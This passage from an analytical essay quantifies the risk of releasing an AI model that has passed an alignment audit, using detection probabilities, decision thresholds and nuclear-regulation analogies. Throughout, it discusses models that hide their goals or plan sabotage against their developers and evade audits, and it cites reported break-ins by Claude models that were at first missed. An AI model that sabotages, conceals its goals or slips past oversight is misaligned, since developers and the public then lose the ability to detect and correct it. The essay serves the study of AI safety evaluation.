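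If every argument might be flawed, the approach could also seem to prohibit everything. Ord and colleagues reply that an act such as dropping a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not doing it seems just as likely to cause disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the same worry about AI by pointing out that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. A second argument can reduce the doubt if it can hold when the first fails. In the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that black holes would decay, that any stable ones would be unable to shed their charge, and that, if both arguments failed, astronomical observations still ruled out rapid growth. In a safety case that relies on an audit, a barrier that works without detecting misalignment can provide the same kind of backup.

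### Observed and true alignment

An audit's findings can provide a bound, but only in one direction. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* defines true alignment as the share of a model's total failures that its developer has found and corrected. If the developer has corrected C failures and U remain hidden, true alignment is C/(C + U). Observed alignment counts only the failures that the usual tests detect, so it is 100% once the developer has corrected those, however large U is.

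An audit then finds X of the U hidden failures, which gives an audited alignment of C/(C + X). Since X can't be greater than U, this figure is an upper bound on true alignment even if nobody knows the detection probability d. A developer that knows d can correct the figure to C/(C + X/d).

Suppose a developer has corrected 90 failures and the audit finds two more. Audited alignment is 90/92, or 0.978.

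| Detection probability d | Estimated hidden failures | Estimated true alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.973 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.47 |

If the developer can defend a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the detection probability d, the corrected estimate is between 0.90 and 0.973. These figures are estimates rather than bounds, because an audit can find more or fewer failures than average by chance.

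The upper bound holds only if the audit has no false positives and the developer adds the audit's findings to the failures already known. It doesn't hold for an audit that estimates a success rate from a sample, because such an audit can underestimate true alignment if the sample contains mostly the hardest cases. The correction also assumes that the audit finds each hidden failure independently and with the same probability. The uneven results in *AuditBench* make that assumption doubtful.

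*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* derives these results from a deliberately simple model that counts every failure equally. An AI with 90 corrected failures and one hidden failure therefore has a true alignment of 0.989, even if the hidden failure is a plan to sabotage its developer.

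## Deciding and reporting under an uncertain detection probability

Whether a developer should release a model depends partly on how bad each outcome would be, so the developer can't decide using only a measure that gives a plan for sabotage the same weight as any other failure.

Suppose the developer in the running example has two options. It can rely on the audit and release the model if the result is clean, or it can delay the release whatever the audit reports. Let the loss from a catastrophe be 1 unit, and suppose that delay costs 0.002 units and removes the risk. Relying on the audit then has an expected loss of 0.001 units, half the cost of delay. (This leaves out the cost of holding back a model that the audit flags.)

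Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss is the expected-utility rule. The rule also gives the risk threshold a meaning. The two options are equally good when the risk multiplied by the loss equals the cost of delay, so

T = cost of delay / loss from a catastrophe = 0.002

The spread of the detection probability d does not affect a one-time choice under this rule if nobody will learn more before making it, as the comparison of Beta(4,1) with Beta(80,20) showed.

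### When a point estimate changes the decision

A point estimate leads to the same decision as the correct mean if both fall on the same side of the threshold. Four shortcuts from the earlier calculations give figures that are too low.

| Shortcut | Point estimate of the risk | Correct mean |
|---|---|---|
| Using the median miss probability for one audit | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| Using the best guess for an audit that is probably excellent but has a 5% chance of being poor | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
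| Cubing the mean miss probability for three audits that share d | 0.00004 | 0.00014 |
| Multiplying the means of m and h when capability drives both | 0.001 | 0.002 |

At a threshold of 0.002, the first three shortcuts do not change the decision, but the fourth hides that the risk has reached the threshold. Each shortcut changes the decision at any threshold between its two figures. At 0.0001, for example, the second and third would both lead a developer to release a model it should hold back.

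### Requiring confidence

A correct mean may not be enough for a regulator who wants 95% confidence that the risk is below the threshold. Under Beta(4,1), the probability that m exceeds x is (1 − x)⁴. Setting this to 0.05 gives x = 0.527, so the 95th percentile of the risk is 0.005 × 0.527, or 0.0026. This is above the 0.002 threshold, so the model fails. The risk exceeds 0.002 when m is above 0.4, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%.

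The argument for this requirement is that the mean risk can fall below the threshold on very little evidence. With a uniform prior, a single caught saboteur gives d a mean of 2/3 and the risk a mean of 0.0017, which is below the threshold. Meeting the confidence requirement would take five catches in a row, since 0.6⁶ is 0.047. The requirement therefore gives a developer that wants to release its model a reason to run more trials.

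A defender of the mean can reply that anyone who finds one catch unconvincing doesn't really believe the uniform prior, and that a more pessimistic prior would solve the problem directly by raising the mean risk. Percentiles can also miss a small chance of a very poor audit. At a threshold of 0.0001, the audit that is probably excellent would pass the confidence test but fail the limit on the mean. A confidence requirement is therefore a useful addition to a limit on the mean, but it can be the less strict of the two.

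### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, because red and black would each need a probability below 0.5, and the two must sum to 1.

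Gilboa and Schmeidler formalised this preference in 1989. The decision maker considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result. For the analyst who would say only that the mean of m lies between 0.12 and 0.42, the expected risk lies between 0.0006 and 0.0021. The worst case is just above 0.002, so the rule favours delay.

But the harm from delay may be ambiguous too. A less careful competitor might release a similar model first, or users might lose a valuable medical tool. If the harm could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003 units, the worst case for delay is 0.003, and the same rule favours relying on the audit. Aversion to ambiguity supports caution only if the developer understands the consequences of delay better than it understands the audit.

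### Irreversible harm

Keivan Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims need much stronger evidence when a failure would be irreversible. Mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, but a system that performs excellently on average can still fail rarely and severely. Where losses have a long tail, Navaie writes, "mean performance is not a summary of the object of interest; the tail is". Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie takes from this the principle that more severe potential harms require more stringent evidence, but does not propose the same number for AI, which has no comparable accident record.

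Assigning a larger loss to the catastrophe captures most of this argument within expected utility. If the ratio of that loss to the loss from delay is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.0002, and the running example's mean of 0.001 is too high to pass. The spread of d still doesn't affect the decision, because it reflects doubt about how likely a catastrophe is, not how bad it would be.

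The reply is weaker if nobody can put a limit on the loss. The expected loss could then depend mostly on outcomes that no one can value, and dividing the cost of delay by the expected loss would give no usable threshold. A government could still set a maximum probability directly, as aviation regulators do, and compare the mean risk with that maximum, but it would no longer have this calculation to justify the number it chose.

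### What it is worth to learn d first

Releasing a model can be hard to undo, while a developer that waits can still release later. If the developer might learn more about d in the meantime, the spread of d matters, because a wide distribution leaves more to learn. This is consistent with expected utility, which can compare learning more before choosing with releasing now or not releasing.

Suppose the developer could learn d exactly before deciding. It would still rely on the audit if d turned out to be above 0.6, so the information would be worth nothing in that case. If d were lower, the developer would delay, paying 0.002 instead of an expected loss of 0.005m. The average saving is

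E[max(0, 0.005m − 0.002)] = 0.005 × E[max(0, m − 0.4)]

The expectation on the right is the area under (1 − x)⁴ from 0.4 to 1, which is 0.6⁵/5, or 0.0156. Multiplying by 0.005 gives 0.000078 units, and dividing that by the loss from delay, 0.002, gives 3.9%.

The 13% chance of exceeding the threshold gives the same figure. When the risk exceeds the threshold, it averages 0.0026, so delay saves 0.0006 on average, and 0.13 × 0.0006 is 0.000078. If a year's delay is as bad as a 0.002 risk, and that harm builds up evenly over the year, the developer should wait about two weeks to learn d, but not a month.

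Real tests are worth less than this, because they don't reveal d exactly. One more trial on a seeded model is worth nothing for this decision, because the developer would still release the model after a miss. The miss would change Beta(4,1) to Beta(4,2), with a mean m of 1/3 and a risk of 0.0017. Two trials could change the decision if the audit missed both models, which has a probability of 1/5 × 2/6, or 1/15, and would raise the risk to 0.00214. Delaying would then save 0.00014, so the expected saving is 0.00014 × 1/15, or 0.5% of the cost of delay.

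These low values assume that the trials carry over to a naturally misaligned model. If there is only an even chance that they do, and d follows Beta(1,4) if they don't, the mean risk is 0.0025 and the developer should delay. Learning d exactly would then be worth 27% of the cost of delay, because it might show that the model was safe enough to release.

| What the developer learns before deciding | Value as a share of the cost of delay |
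|---|---|
| Exact d, if the trials carry over | 3.9% |
| One more trial, if the trials carry over | 0 |
| Two more trials, if the trials carry over | 0.5% |
| Exact d, with an even chance that the trials carry over | 27% |
| Only whether the trials carry over, starting from an even chance | 25% |

The last row is easy to check. If the trials carry over, the risk is 0.001 and the developer saves 0.001 by releasing the model. If they don't, the risk is 0.004 and the developer delays as planned. The expected saving is half of 0.001, or 0.0005, which is 25% of 0.002. Settling whether the trials carry over provides over 90% of the value of knowing d exactly, so a developer with a limited testing budget should spend most of it on that question.

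### How nuclear regulators use the mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean values with its acceptance guidelines. For changes to a plant, it considers an increase in the frequency of core damage very small if it is below one in a million per reactor per year. An increase of up to ten times that can be acceptable if the plant's total frequency is below about one in 10,000. The boundaries aren't sharp, and the regulator examines a proposal more closely as its figures approach them.

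The mean is only the start of the comparison. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), an earlier edition of its guidance on probabilistic risk assessments, separates three kinds of epistemic uncertainty. For an alignment audit they would be:

- **Parameter uncertainty** is about the values of inputs, such as d when the trials are relevant.
- **Model uncertainty** is about the assumptions behind the calculation, such as whether the trials carry over and whether m and h are linked.
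- **Completeness uncertainty** is about risks that the analysis leaves out, such as a route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

The simulated mean already accounts for parameter uncertainty. For model uncertainty, analysts change one assumption at a time to find those that could alter the comparison with the guideline, which the guidance calls "key" assumptions. In the running example, at a threshold of 0.002, the break-even analysis found that whether the trials carry over is a key assumption and the choice of prior is not.

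No distribution for d covers a risk that is missing from the risk model. For unquantified risks, the NRC discusses monitoring a plant's performance, limiting the scope of a modification and adding compensatory measures. A developer could similarly monitor a new AI model closely, or release it first to a small group of users and stop if something goes wrong.

Navaie's statement that nuclear regulators "do not judge safety by expected outcomes" is compatible with this practice if the two refer to different averages. The regulator averages over what analysts don't know about the frequency of a severe accident, but it doesn't let a plant's good average performance make up for rare disasters. It also requires backup safeguards however low the calculated frequency is.

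### The Lewis committee and error bounds

Nuclear analysts learned early that a published range can be far too narrow. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with error bounds. After criticism of the study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its 1978 report, the group couldn't determine whether the estimate was too high or too low. It was certain that the error bounds were too narrow but couldn't say by how much. Its reasons included inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty through the calculation.

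In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Lewis's group had still recommended wider use of the method of tracing accidents through event trees and fault trees.

Error bounds that are too narrow can also make the mean too low. The Reactor Safety Study used lognormal distributions and reported medians. If the median of such a distribution stays fixed, widening the error factor from 3 to 10 raises the mean from 1.25 to 2.7 times the median. Even someone who uses only the mean therefore needs the analyst to get the spread right.

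The same criticism would apply to a report on the running example that gave only the 90% range from Beta(4,1). That range reflects the small number of trials but not the doubt about whether their results carry over. If there is a 50% chance that they do, the upper end of the range rises from 0.0026 to 0.0049, almost the risk with no audit.

### *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

Estimates of AI catastrophe have often had no error bounds. Bates tried to correct this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay for a forecasting contest. Bates started from a six-step argument by Joseph Carlsmith, in which every step must happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. The steps include strong incentives to build advanced AI systems, difficulty in aligning them and a failure to contain the ones that seek power. Carlsmith had given each step a single probability, which together produced an initial estimate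 of about 5% by 2070.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one picked at random for each question. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the simulated odds. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

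The method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the absence of visible alien civilisations. They wanted to estimate the probability that we are alone, so the shape of the distribution was essential. If a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we would see none.

For a decision about AI risk, however, the mean is the relevant figure, and using distributions didn't lower it. The 18.7% was calculated from geometric means of odds. Bates later multiplied the ordinary means instead and got 9.7%, which is also the ordinary mean of the simulations. The two agree because spreading out independent factors around their means doesn't change the mean of their product, just as spreading out d doesn't change the expected risk from one audit. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising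 the simulations with a geometric mean. The geometric mean is also too low in the running example, where it is about 0.0006 although the probability of catastrophe is 0.001.

Bates accepts that people can argue about the right average, and puts more weight on the distribution itself. But the distribution is also flawed, because it treats disagreement between people as independent uncertainty about each step. Suppose one expert gives all six steps a probability of 0.9 and another gives them all 0.2. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives totals of 53% and 0.006%, with a mean of 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives each step a mean of 0.55, and the mean total is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, and random mixing discards that correlation.

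Readers raised this objection, and Bates called it the essay's biggest limitation. To check its effect, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers. The geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to about 2.3%, but the ordinary mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Murray and colleagues avoided the problem in their cyberattack models by drawing all the factors in each repetition from a single expert.

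It is also unclear what the distribution describes. An audit method has a long-run detection rate, at least in a thought experiment, and more trials could reveal it. It is harder to say what further observation would show that the risk of an event that can happen only once is 3%. Saying that half of possible worlds have a lower risk may describe little more than the spread of opinion in the survey.

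Bates could reply that widespread disagreement is a sign of ignorance, and that some of it is about facts people could learn, such as how hard it is to contain a misaligned system. The essay therefore recommends more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That recommendation is reasonable even if the 1.6% figure is wrong, as long as the answer could change what someone does.

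### Ratings in words

Developers can avoid arguments about averages by describing risk in words instead of numbers, but people may then disagree about what the words mean. Axios reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

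A reader can't tell which part of the risk went up. The break-ins by Claude models could suggest that models are more willing to cause harm (raising p), that oversight is less likely to detect it (raising m), or that containment is weaker (raising h). The two reports also cover different models, and the August one defines the threat more broadly. According to Axios, Anthropic was also less confident about Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

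The fourth break-in, which Anthropic's first search missed, happened in January 2026 and, according to Anthropic, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. It had already happened, unnoticed, when the company called the risk very low. Its discovery is stronger evidence about the chance of missing misbehaviour than about any change in the models between February and August. Anthropic could have recorded that distinction in a numerical estimate with separate values for p, m and h.

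The boundaries between the words are also flexible. The February report rated four threats, three of them as "very low" or "very low but not negligible" and one as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic then summarised all four as "low". The rating for novel chemical and biological weapons is more informative than the others because it mentions substantial uncertainty, but it is unclear whether "low" is a mean or a best guess. If it is a best guess, the mean could be several times higher.

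Research on climate reports suggests that readers interpret terms such as "very unlikely" in different ways. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought such terms conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions were. Putting a numerical range beside each term brought the answers closer to what the climate scientists meant.

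### Whether ranges damage trust

A developer might worry that publishing a wide range would make its estimate look worthless. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested the effect of ranges in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read figures on topics such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figures were uncertain.

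People who saw a range understood that the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. The verbal statements caused most of the loss of trust. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found a compatible pattern across earlier experiments. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reports of disagreement between experts tended to have negative effects.

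These results support publishing the range, but they may not fully apply here. Official statistics usually have narrow ranges, while the top of the running example's 90% range is about 40 times the bottom. The participants were mostly members of the public with no decision to make. A board or regulator facing a release decision may react differently, especially if the range includes the threshold.

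AI safety researchers publish few numbers of this kind. In a pilot with only one rater, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risk, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. A separate assessment of eight papers found almost no structured accounts of uncertainty with quantified residual risk.

A useful risk statement must also specify whose risk it describes. Anthropic's February report distinguishes the risk its own models add from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, and a threshold for one doesn't apply to the other. Readers also need to know the terms of any outside review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review of the August report, and that it made no redactions.

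### A model risk statement

For the running example, a developer could write:

Our mean estimate of the probability that this model is dangerously misaligned, passes our audit and causes a catastrophe is 0.001, which is below our threshold of 0.002. Uncertainty about the audit's detection probability gives a 90% range of 0.00006 to 0.0026, with a 13% chance that the risk exceeds the threshold. If we give the audit no credit, the estimate is 0.005, which is above the threshold. We assume throughout that the probability of dangerous misalignment is 0.05 and the probability of catastrophe if we miss it is 0.1, and the range doesn't include our uncertainty about either. We credit the audit because it caught all three models in three trials, but those models sabotaged openly. We assume that these results apply to a model that hides its goals, that staff would act on a bad finding, and that models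 which are harder to catch are no more dangerous. If there is only an even chance that the trials apply, the estimate rises to 0.0025 and we should delay release. We would also delay if the audit missed both models in two further trials. Catching models trained to conceal their goals would make us more confident in the estimate than catching more open saboteurs.
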